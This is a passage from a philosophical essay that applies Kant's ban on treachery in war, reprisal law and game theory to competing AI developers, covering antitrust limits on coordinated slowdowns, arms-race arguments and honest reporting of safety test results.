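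The international lawyer Oona Hathaway, another of Ripstein's commentators, objects that he overlooks the voluntary side of international law, in which states can agree to short-term constraints because these serve their long-term interests. This is a sensible account of why states sign such treaties, but it also reintroduces reciprocity, because a state that accepted a constraint to serve its interests will want to know why it should keep to it when the benefits stop.

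### The unjust enemy

Kant defines an unjust enemy in §60 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:349) as one whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim (a principle on which somebody acts) that would make peace among nations impossible if everyone adopted it. His example is the violation of public treaties, since nobody could end a war by treaty if states in general broke treaties when it suited them.

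Kant says that a state's right against such an enemy has no limits of quantity or degree, but it does have limits of quality. The injured state may use all its strength, but only through permissible means. It can raise a larger army, blockade more ports and fight for longer, but it cannot send a poisoner. Shell explains that degree is unlimited because the war's purpose is self-preservation, not punishment. Punishment has to be proportionate to the crime, whereas each state may judge for itself how much force its survival requires. The remaining limits depend on the possibility of future mutual trust, not on proportion.

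Kant's account of the unjust enemy is the clearest evidence that he did not think a breach cancels the ban. He describes an enemy that has already shown it can't be trusted to keep its word, and he permits the maximum force against it, but he still forbids the same means. He has good reason to. Once the deed is known, a state that answers treachery with treachery has also publicly acted on a maxim that would make peace impossible, so by Kant's definition it becomes an unjust enemy too.

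The passage seems to contradict the essay on peace, where Kant says that neither party in a war can be declared an unjust enemy, because there is no judge (8:346–347). The two statements are consistent if they concern different questions. Deciding which state has the better claim to a province requires a court, but other states can see for themselves that a government has broken a treaty it signed. Even so, Kant ends §60 by calling the phrase "unjust enemy" redundant in a lawless condition, because that condition is itself unjust. He adds that it would be wrong to resist a just enemy, who would therefore not be an enemy.

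Commentators draw different conclusions from this. According to Bernstein's review *Kant and the End of War* (2013), Howard Williams thinks unjust enemies are worse only in degree than states whose leaders are a little less cynical. *Kant und der ungerechte Feind* (2011) presents the unjust enemy as a spoiler of the process by which states build international law. Carl Schmitt and Brian Orend read the passage as evidence that Kant was a just war theorist, who thinks war can be right under certain conditions. Santiago Oropeza (2022) rejects this reading because practical reason, for Kant, forbids war altogether. None of these readings releases the injured state from the limits on means. Williams's reading gives that state a further reason for caution, because a government that sees only a difference of degree between itself and its enemy will find it harder to claim special rights.

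Kant also says that once other nations have united and beaten the unjust enemy, they may not divide up its land and make the state disappear. They may, however, have its people accept a new constitution that is less favourable to war. This is close to what the Americans did in Japan, so it answers McMahan's example better than anything in the essay on peace. But it is hard to reconcile with the fifth preliminary article, the strict ban on forcible interference.

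The American philosopher Michael Walzer is more cautious. In a preface to the fourth edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, the book that revived the modern debate, he writes that resistance to aggression normally stops when the aggressor is defeated, and that a negotiated peace presumably follows. The Allies did not go to war in 1939 to transform the German state, although they ended up doing so.

If an enemy's conduct can justify an exception to one strict prohibition, it might also justify one to the sixth article. Kant does not say why it doesn't. The likely reason is that when many nations openly impose a new constitution and leave the people a state of their own, they remove an obstacle to peace, whereas a false surrender adds one. The exception therefore has the same purpose as the rule. This defence is reasonable, but it means that "irrespective of circumstances" fits the fifth article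 less well than Kant claimed.

### An example with numbers

An example with invented figures shows the difference between the two views. Suppose that an act of treachery would gain a state 10 units of whatever it values, and that a later agreement with its rival would be worth 100. If the rival has kept the rule, the chance of an agreement is 30 percent, and treachery would reduce it to 10 percent. The state would gain 10 units from treachery but lose an expected 20, because its chance of an agreement worth 100 would fall by 20 percentage points.

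Now suppose the rival's treachery has already cut the chance to 5 percent. The state's own treachery could then lower it by at most 5 percentage points.

| | Chance of agreement before the state acts | Chance after its treachery | Expected loss | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has kept the rule | 30% | 10% | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Rival has broken the rule | 5% | 0% at worst | 5 at most | 10 | +5 or more |

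If the ban rests only on the value of a future agreement, it weakens as that agreement becomes less likely. With these figures, it no longer holds once the chance of agreement falls below 10 percent, because the state then has less than 10 left to lose. The ban is therefore weakest in the most bitter conflicts, where people need it most.

The law-of-war scholar Watts writes in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one instance of perfidy can permanently compromise humanitarian exchange between enemies. He means this as a measure of how serious perfidy is, and it is a strong warning against the first breach. But if it were literally true in a given war, the chance of agreement after that breach would be close to zero, and on this calculation the injured side would have no reason to hold back.

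Suspicion of a breach can change a state's calculation even without proof. If the state is 60 percent sure that its rival has cheated, its expected loss from treachery is at most 60 percent of 5 plus 40 percent of 20, which is 11, so it should still refrain. At 70 percent the figure falls to 9.5 and treachery becomes the better choice. The break-even point is two-thirds. A single intelligence report can easily move a frightened government from 60 to 70 percent, and its rival may be making the same calculation.

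Someone who defends the ban by its results can improve the calculation, though, because the figure of 5 assumes that the chance of agreement stays where the rival's breach left it, and trust sometimes recovers. If continued restraint would raise the chance back to 20 percent over the next few years, then treachery that rules out the recovery loses 20, which is more than it gains. Enemies who broke their word to each other have often made peace later, under new governments or after both sides grew tired. So even on this view, a state should be slow to conclude that it has nothing left to lose.

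But the improved calculation still depends on a forecast, and in some wars a pessimistic forecast will be correct. Kant's prohibition includes no forecast. Whether that is a strength depends on what it means to keep peace possible. It could mean not lowering the chance of peace by too much, or acting on a principle that all enemies could follow and still be able to make peace.

The sixth article is worded to forbid hostilities that would make future trust impossible, which fits the reading about chances. Elsewhere Kant mostly speaks of principles. He defines the unjust enemy by what would happen if everyone adopted its maxim, and says in §57 that states must fight on principles that always leave it possible to enter a lawful condition.

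The reading in terms of principles works better for treachery. It explains why the officer in the outpost is not free to copy the enemy, and he can apply it without estimating the prospects of a peace conference while under fire. It is also practical, because an enemy can rely on a ban only if it does not lapse whenever the other side becomes pessimistic about peace. The reading in terms of chances still matters because it explains why anyone would care about such principles. If lasting peace were impossible whatever states did, it would be odd to insist on fighting by principles that leave room for it.

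### Reprisals and what states actually do

Modern treaties on the conduct of war have moved a long way toward the unconditional view. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every state in the war had joined it, so one small outsider could release all the others. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 commits the parties to respect the convention "in all circumstances". In the official commentary, Jean Pictet of the Red Cross calls this a series of unilateral engagements, which bind each party even if the other side breaks them.

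Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one party normally lets the others suspend or end a treaty, but paragraph 5 makes a matching exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. The reason, unlike Kant's, is that a prisoner of war has not broken any treaty, so it would be unjust to make him suffer for what his government did. This supports an unconditional rule wherever retaliation falls on third parties, but it does not by itself show that a state must keep its word to a government that has betrayed it.

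A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits in response to an enemy's unlawful act, to make the enemy stop. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in a state's hands, and the First Additional Protocol of 1977 extends the ban to civilians generally. The United States never ratified the protocol. Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol forbids. It may do so only after a formal warning and only to make the enemy stop.

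The reprisals still permitted are mostly against the enemy's armed forces, for instance with a weapon the law normally forbids. Lawyers require such a reprisal to be a last resort, proportionate, and ordered at a high level, and to end when the enemy complies. These treaties neither expressly permit nor expressly forbid answering perfidy with perfidy, but it would be hard to justify as a reprisal. To change its enemy's behaviour, a government has to announce what it is doing and promise to stop, and the enemy has to believe the promise. A false surrender makes the enemy less likely to believe it. It also endangers soldiers who later surrender sincerely, whom the conventions protect from reprisals.

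Reprisals have a mixed record even when they are carried out openly. In October 1942 Germany shackled more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners after finding that commandos had tied up captured Germans. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in response, and Germany then shackled more of theirs. Britain and Canada stopped in December, but Germany kept some prisoners in chains for most of another year.

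In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow examined how typical such exchanges are. He looked at twentieth-century wars between states, up to the Gulf War of 1991, and graded how well each state kept the rules toward each opponent. He graded each subject separately, such as chemical weapons, prisoners, aerial bombing, civilians and cease-fires. He then used statistical models to compare each side's record with its opponent's, and to test whether ratifying the relevant treaty or being a democracy made a difference.

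Morrow found that the two sides' conduct tended to match, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also kept the rules better if they had ratified them, while ratification made little difference to the conduct of other states. Compliance was better for chemical weapons, which governments can control from the top, than for the treatment of civilians, where any soldier can commit a violation on his own. Violations by individual soldiers raise the same problem that accidents do in tit for tat, because an opponent may not be able to tell whether a government ordered a crime or failed to prevent it.

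The study is good evidence that states behave as though the rules were reciprocal, even the ones they promised to keep in all circumstances, but weaker evidence that reciprocity causes the restraint. Two governments that hate each other may both mistreat prisoners from the first week without either copying the other. Even if retaliation does keep states in line, that would not show that it has to be treacherous. Morrow's comparison of records also does not show which responses to a breach work best.

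### When keeping the rule means catastrophe

The objection to an unconditional rule becomes much stronger if treachery would save the state's people from slaughter and so gain it 1,000 instead of 10. An expected loss of 20 then looks small. A state that no longer exists also cannot make peace with anyone, so strict obedience might defeat the rule's purpose.

Kant was unsympathetic to arguments of this kind. He discusses the saying that justice should prevail even if all the rogues in the world perish, and remarks that the world "will by no means perish by there coming to be fewer evil human beings" (8:379, quoted in Shell). This does not help a small nation that the rogues are about to destroy.

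In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a government may override the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Churchill. The danger has to be close and of an extraordinary and horrifying kind, which ordinary defeat is not. Walzer thinks that Nazism met this standard, and that Britain could perhaps defend bombing German cities while it stood alone and had no other way to hurt Germany. He does not extend this defence to the later raids, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany was losing.

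His own example shows the danger of the exception, because most of the bombs fell after the emergency had passed. With the aircraft built and the crews trained, the commanders found new reasons to go on. Governments also decide for themselves when they are in an emergency. Williams, again according to Bernstein, makes a similar objection to Rawls's term "outlaw states", which Williams thinks is loose enough to cover the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

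Treachery is also a poor candidate for such an exception. Walzer was concerned with bombing, which can at least be thought to decide a war, whereas a false surrender usually wins only an outpost. A harder case would be if the British had invited Hitler to sham peace talks in 1940 and ended the war by killing him there. Few people would condemn them for it, and it seems almost inhuman to insist that they should have let the war go on.

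One can concede this without giving up the rule. Walzer holds that leaders who override people's rights in an emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt for it. Kant makes a comparable distinction in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:235–236), where a shipwrecked man saves himself by pushing another off a plank. A court should not punish him, because drowning was certain and punishment was not, so no threat of punishment could have deterred him. But he still had no right to do it. By this reasoning, the British government might deserve to be excused for the sham talks, but it could not claim that Hitler's broken promises had made treachery permissible or treat the case as a precedent for the next war. The excuse would also depend on the catastrophe alone, so a rival's breach that falls short of one would not be grounds for it.

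Kant argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant's own test of universal law allows this lie. The murderer supposes that the householder does not know what he is planning, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers in this position, and it would still work.

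Lying to the murderer fails the requirement never to use people merely as means, so Korsgaard proposes two levels of moral requirement. The first, stricter one sets the ideal for how people should treat each other. They may have to depart from it when dealing with evil, because otherwise wrongdoers like the murderer can use their decency as a tool. Even then, their actions must pass the test of universal law.

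Korsgaard's own test suggests that treachery against a treacherous enemy is not equivalent to lying to the murderer. An army that has faked surrenders knows what it has done, and usually knows that its victims know. If armies always answered treachery with treachery, it would expect a trap behind the next white flag and shoot at it, so the trick would stop working. The principle of answering treachery with treachery therefore fails even the lower standard. It might pass if the enemy believed that nobody had noticed its breach, since that enemy would be in the murderer's position, and there Korsgaard's view probably does permit more deception than Kant's. But other armies would eventually hear of the false surrender and be less ready to accept the next one from anybody.

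### Withdrawing a concession

The officer in the outpost can instead fight on or try to break out after dark. If soldiers of the treacherous army later offer to surrender, he can order them to come out one at a time, unarmed and with their hands up. In each case he responds to the enemy's breach without inviting trust in order to betray it.

The older law of war makes this distinction. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, if one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. A commander need not receive every envoy who comes under a white flag, and an envoy who uses his position to commit treachery loses his protection. But an army may not pretend to observe an armistice it has secretly decided to break. International lawyers also distinguish reprisals from retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as cutting off aid or expelling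 diplomats. A state needs no special justification for retorsion, because the state is only withdrawing something it was free not to give.

Tit for tat blurs this difference because the players in Axelrod's game have only two moves, so a player who wants to stop cooperating has to do exactly what the cheat did. Real rivals have many possible responses and can get most of the benefits of reciprocity without treachery. They can stop making sacrifices for a rival who makes none, and they can penalize cheating.

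Companies can draw the same distinction. An AI developer that delayed a model because it expected its rivals to do the same can release it when they do not. If it had promised the delay, whether it may release the model depends largely on whether it stated its conditions openly when it made the promise. It can also stop sharing its safety research with a rival that shares nothing in return. But the rival's breach does not entitle it to announce that the delay continues while it trains in secret.

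Withdrawing a concession can also damage trust, particularly if the other side does not know why. A state or company that withdraws one should therefore say which breach it is answering and what would persuade it to resume. It can then reverse the step, as the British and Canadians did when they unshackled their prisoners. A false surrender is much harder to take back. Sometimes an open response will be too weak, and the cheat will keep part of what he gained. Anyone who holds the unconditional view has to accept that loss, even when it is not small.

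## How far rules for states at war apply to competing companies

Any of several differences between competing companies and states at war could make the comparison fail. Kant's argument for the sixth article starts from the fact that no court can judge between warring states and enforce its ruling. If one American AI developer breaks a contract with another, the injured company can sue, and a court can decide who was right and seize assets to enforce its decision. Companies also buy one another, go bankrupt, and compete for decades without ever signing a peace treaty.

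### Courts above the companies

American developers are subject to courts. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users brought a proposed class action in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, claiming that the four companies' slowdown harms subscribers and violates antitrust law. In November, four nonprofit groups filed nearly the opposite complaint in a state court in San Francisco. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they want a judge to stop five developers from building or deploying new models because the companies are allegedly endangering public health.

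These companies are subjects of a state, so Kant would not say that they live in a lawless condition. The state's laws against fraud, computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets already cover much of what the sixth article would have to cover between governments. A company cheated by a rival can go to court instead of asking whether it may cheat back.

But a judge also needs a law to apply, and no American statute yet limits how fast a developer may make its models more capable. Both groups of plaintiffs rely on general competition laws. American companies therefore resemble Kant's states more closely on the pace of development than on contracts or theft.

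Much less law governs relations between companies in different countries. An American judge cannot make Moonshot open a data centre in China to inspectors, and a Chinese judge has no more power over Anthropic. No common court can compel either government. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei rejecting a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and no court can remove that worry. So Kant's starting point fits relations between American and Chinese developers well, but fits relations between two Californian ones only in part.

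### Buying a rival

Kant's second article, which forbids acquiring other states, does not apply to companies. Shareholders own a company and may sell it, whereas nobody can own a state. Employees who dislike the buyer can resign, which is much easier than leaving a country. A merger is also a normal way for a business rivalry to end. OpenAI even promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

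A small part of Kant's worry about the acquisition of states still applies to companies. A buyer usually takes over a company's contracts, but it may not feel obliged to keep a safety promise that the old management made in a blog post, and competitors who relied on the promise have no say in the sale. This is a reason to make any later agreement binding on successors, but it does not justify a ban on takeovers.

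The third and fifth articles have closer counterparts among companies, since one company's build-up of capability can alarm its rivals as a standing army does, and a company can sabotage another without owning it.

### Whether the race has to end in an agreement

The most serious difference is that competing companies, unlike states at war, don't have to make peace, so they don't need a rule that keeps peace possible. Two supermarkets can undercut each other for fifty years without negotiating. If one fails, its customers shop elsewhere and most of its staff find other work.

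AI development could turn out the same way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that it may be a perpetual race, in which companies simply try to stay ahead of each other. They also cite research suggesting that such races tend to end with one company entrenched as leader, and that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. One might conclude that the best outcome is for a careful company to win by a wide margin, in which case there would be no later agreement to protect.

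Kant's rule therefore applies to AI developers only if they will at some point need an agreement with each other or a law over them all, and only if none of them can safely win by eliminating the others.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, offer the most developed argument that these conditions hold, although they write about the United States and China, not companies. They leave open whether anyone will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They take two assumptions from those who want America to race for it: that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions the race defeats its own purpose.

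If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival state's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival could avoid an attack in three cases. The nuclear power might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. The rival might keep its project secret, which is unlikely because the project would use so much energy and so many chips. Or the nuclear power might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that neither state has time to spare for safety.

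If the state finishes anyway, it will have a system that can overpower any army, which is the worst possible kind to lose control of. An advantage that large probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to develop controls. Even if the system obeys, the few people who command it gain enormous power over their own country and could stage a coup much more easily.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Their printed grid of payoffs, read in the usual order, would make holding back the best choice in every case, which contradicts their explanation. Arranged to fit the explanation, the payoffs to one side are these:

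| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better once *p* exceeds one-ninth, about 11 percent. That threshold is low, but the figures are only illustrative. If being left behind were a catastrophe worth −20 instead of 0, a state would have to be more than 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back. In both versions, a deception that lowers confidence below the threshold can start a race that neither side wanted.

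Companies face a stronger temptation to race. A developer that races while the others hold back gains customers, staff and investors, so the 2 in the table might be a 12. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust alone no longer helps, because a company certain of its rival's restraint would still race. A fine of 5 for racing would change this by lowering the payoff from racing to 7 if the rival held back and −4 if it raced, in each case less than the payoff from holding back.

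This is roughly why the developers are asking for rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a law can secure general compliance, while OpenAI wants common safety guidelines so that a careful company does not lose out to a careless one. The developers are speaking partly out of self-interest, but their statements support the first condition. Trust is still necessary even with a fine, because somebody has to negotiate the rule and whoever enforces it has to find out which companies are racing.

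The second condition depends more on what AI turns out to be. The military part of Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to companies only indirectly, because governments would react to them. The part about losing control applies directly, because a company that had bankrupted every competitor would be no safer from a system it could not control. They also mention a single company among the possible holders of excessive power. But if superintelligence is far off or much weaker than they assume, a developer might well win as an ordinary firm does, and its rivals would need only the usual protections of commercial law.

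*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, gives further reasons for doubt. In it, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power can use decoys, isolated systems and other ways of delivering its weapons, and an attacker could never test its plan properly. If he is right, the second condition is met, because neither side can eliminate the other. But losing the race is also less frightening, so there is less need for an agreement to stop the race. Fearon does expect AI to spread weapons of mass destruction to small groups. No single developer could prevent that by behaving well, which suggests that some common rules would still be needed.

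Sarah Kreps thinks most of the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before general AI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety. Brundage seems to have the better case about companies, since transparency does not remove the commercial pressure to cut corners. But even Kreps's argument does not support deceiving a rival, because it depends on transparency.

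The sharpest disagreement is about verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into military and commercial secrets. They propose a smaller "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware for military systems. Companies might join to keep access to lucrative markets. An agreement depends more on trust when it is harder to verify, so their view strengthens the case for norms that preserve trust.

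### Bluffing, and competition within limits

Many business people would think it too solemn to apply Kant's rules to competition between companies. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a much-debated 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Albert Carr compared business to poker. Poker players conceal their strength and mislead each other about their intentions, and nobody thinks worse of them for it outside the game. Carr argued that business is also a game with its own ethics, in which an executive may exaggerate and conceal as long as he stays within the law, since everyone knows that the others do the same. He added that an executive who refuses to bluff puts his company at a disadvantage.

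Carr is right about some bluffs. A developer that hints at a March release while planning one for January does not betray its competitors' trust. They know that companies guard their launch dates, so they have no right to rely on the hint. This is a ruse, like an army leaving campfires burning in an empty camp. Carr also did not defend cheating with marked cards, which ruins the game.

But poker players bet their own money and chose to play, while most people who will live with the effects of AI have done neither. Poker players also don't need to believe each other after the game. Rival AI developers might need to, if they had to agree on how to handle an emergency. A developer that had bluffed about an earlier emergency would then be harder to believe.

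The philosopher Joseph Heath objects to Carr in essays collected in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He agrees that competitors may do things to each other that would be unkind elsewhere, such as driving a rival out of business. Society permits this because competition lowers prices and improves products, and the permission covers only conduct that serves those ends. Heath thinks it is wrong for a company to exploit failures of competition by hiding defects, shifting costs onto outsiders or keeping newcomers out of the market, even where this is legal. Similarly, athletes are supposed to try to beat each other, but doping defeats the purpose of the contest.

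The AI industry has several of the market failures that worry Heath. Askell and colleagues note that buyers can judge the safety of a complex model no better than passengers can judge the safety of aviation software. Harm also reaches people who never bought the product. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. The usual justification for competition therefore doesn't cover a developer that wins by skipping tests.

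Competition can also spread good practices, which war rarely does. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in that practice. The blogger likes this but objects that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a faster race for superintelligence.

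Heath gives a better account of business than Carr does, but his limits mainly protect customers and outsiders. With them, he can explain why a false safety claim is wrong even if rivals can never reach an agreement. He offers less on what one developer owes another, and Kant's argument is still useful on that question where its two conditions hold.

### Borrowing for the race

Kant worried that war debt makes fighting easy to begin and that a bankruptcy hurts states outside the quarrel. AI developers also spend money they have not yet earned. Anthropic has made very large commitments for chips and servers, and a Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, says that the company's listing documents show debts of over $100 billion for computing and data centres. That figure comes from a hostile critic and needs checking. A commitment to buy computing capacity is not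 a loan, though the company would still have to pay for either if it slowed down.

This fits Kant's first worry fairly well. A developer with very large fixed costs needs revenue from new models, so it has less room to accept an agreement that delays them. Still, UA.News reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research. Its obligations did not prevent a delay of that length.

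The second worry also has a counterpart among companies. Tom's Guide reports that demonstrators outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices on 9 November were concerned that the AI boom could contribute to a wider downturn. A failure on this scale would hurt people who never lent the company anything.

Kant opposed borrowing for war but allowed it for domestic needs such as grain stores. That distinction cannot be applied to a data centre, because the same chips train the next model and answer customers' questions today. A company's lenders also choose to take on the risk and charge for it, whereas Kant's ruler could leave his subjects to repay the debt. If a developer fails, a bankruptcy court divides its assets, and the next owner can use the chips just as well.

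Kant's remedy, an alliance against the borrower, does not fit either, because competitors who allied against one company could be taking part in an illegal boycott. The fourth article is then reduced to advice, with a good deal of latitude, that a developer should avoid obligations it can meet only by racing ahead regardless of what its rivals agree to.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

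Kant's states could sign a peace treaty without anyone's permission, but American companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", by whether they harm competition on balance. A joint delay of new models resembles an agreement to limit output.

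A good motive may not make an agreement to limit competition legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. The engineers' argument was plausible, and AI developers would probably have to make a similar one.

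In September 2026 OpenAI asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, which relays a report in *Wired*. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, also says that OpenAI asked Congress for clarity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for such a slowdown.

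Yet NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. The two positions are compatible if the talks were about something narrower. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relies on Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Comparing ways to test a model is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release one.

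Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", an attempt to keep out challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A leader has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, though none of this proves bad faith.

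Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal would let companies warn each other of dangers but not agree to slow down. It would also bring American developers closer together, partly to defend against Chinese developers, with whom an agreement is hardest to reach.

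In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists about joint slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another wanted government regulation instead. The subscribers' suit continues, and in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

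Those subscribers do accept one way of slowing down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Each company may also decide on its own to delay a model. A later agreement on pace in the United States will therefore probably have to be a statute or a government-approved arrangement.

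Competition law also limits how developers can build trust. Opposing generals can meet and exchange assurances, but if two chief executives privately promise each other to delay a release, that promise could be used as evidence in an antitrust suit. They have to rely more on public statements, outside evaluators and what they tell lawmakers. If those become unreliable, the companies have few lawful ways left to reassure each other.

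### When a norm toward rivals is strict

Most of what developers do to each other is ordinary competition and needs no rule from Kant. His sixth article has a counterpart only where a later agreement matters and the rivals need some trust to reach it. A norm toward rivals is strict if breaking it destroys the trust or the means that a later agreement would need.

A developer need only trust that a competitor means what it says when it makes an offer or reports on its own conduct. Channels for negotiation, honest evaluators and records that an inspector can check help make that trust possible. When both companies are in one country, a court may be able to repair some of the damage from a breach of trust, so the strict norms matter most across borders and on questions that no law yet covers.

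A company applying the criterion should ask whether rivals could still reach an agreement and check compliance if they all acted as it did. If it asked instead whether its own breach would ruin a particular negotiation, it would be judging in its own favour. Developers could still agree on safety rules if they all cut their prices, but if they all bribed the inspectors, no rule that depended on inspection would be worth signing.

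## Honesty about what a model can do and how safe it is

Suppose a developer tests a new model twenty times to see whether it will help a stranger break into a power station's computers, and it helps in five of the tests. The developer could lie and report that the model always refused. It could describe only the fifteen refusals and let readers assume those were all the tests. It could publish nothing. Or it could say that it ran the tests, that it is withholding the results because they would help attackers, and that a regulator has seen them.

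Rivals do not learn in any of these cases that the model failed five times in twenty. But a false or selective report makes them believe something untrue, which they may act on, while silence only leaves them ignorant. If the developer says openly that it is withholding the result, they also know what they are missing and can ask for it.

### Whether Kant requires disclosure

Kant forbids a state at war from using its subjects to spread false reports, but neither of his lists of forbidden means requires a state to tell its enemy how many guns it has. He also knew that information about strength can be dangerous, as his worry about visible hoards of treasure shows.

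Kant's publicity test may seem to demand more. It condemns plans that can succeed only in secret because everyone would oppose them in the open (8:381). In an example that Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez discuss, Kant applies the test to states that plan to attack a neighbour merely because it has grown alarmingly strong. Announcing this policy would lead the neighbour to strike first and so bring on the trouble "still more certainly and quickly" (8:384).

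However, the test applies to the policy, and announcing a policy of secrecy does not give away the secrets. Bank customers know that the combination of the safe is secret, and the safe still works. Similarly, a developer can say openly that it does not publish its training methods. But if it announced that it publishes only the test results that make its models look safe, readers would stop trusting the results, so that policy fails the test. Silence also fails if it works only while nobody suspects there is something to ask about.

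Feints also pass the test. An army can state in its manual that it uses feints, and the next one may still work because the enemy doesn't know which movement is false. False surrenders fail the test because they would not work if the army announced that it used them.

### Treachery and ruse

Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to be wounded, to be a civilian or to want to negotiate under a white flag. The article permits ruses, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The glossary of the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise counts "dissemination of false information" as a lawful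 ruse.

Kant is stricter than the modern rule. In 1944 the Allies used false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that they would land near Calais instead of in Normandy. The modern rule would allow the radio traffic, but Kant's words about false reports seem to forbid it. Few people today would call the deception dishonourable, and it did not stop the Germans from surrendering a year later. It seems better to read the ban in light of Kant's reason for it, that such means destroy the trust a lasting peace needs. On this reading, which is narrower than what Kant wrote, the ban would cover reports that the enemy is invited to rely on, but not every false rumour.

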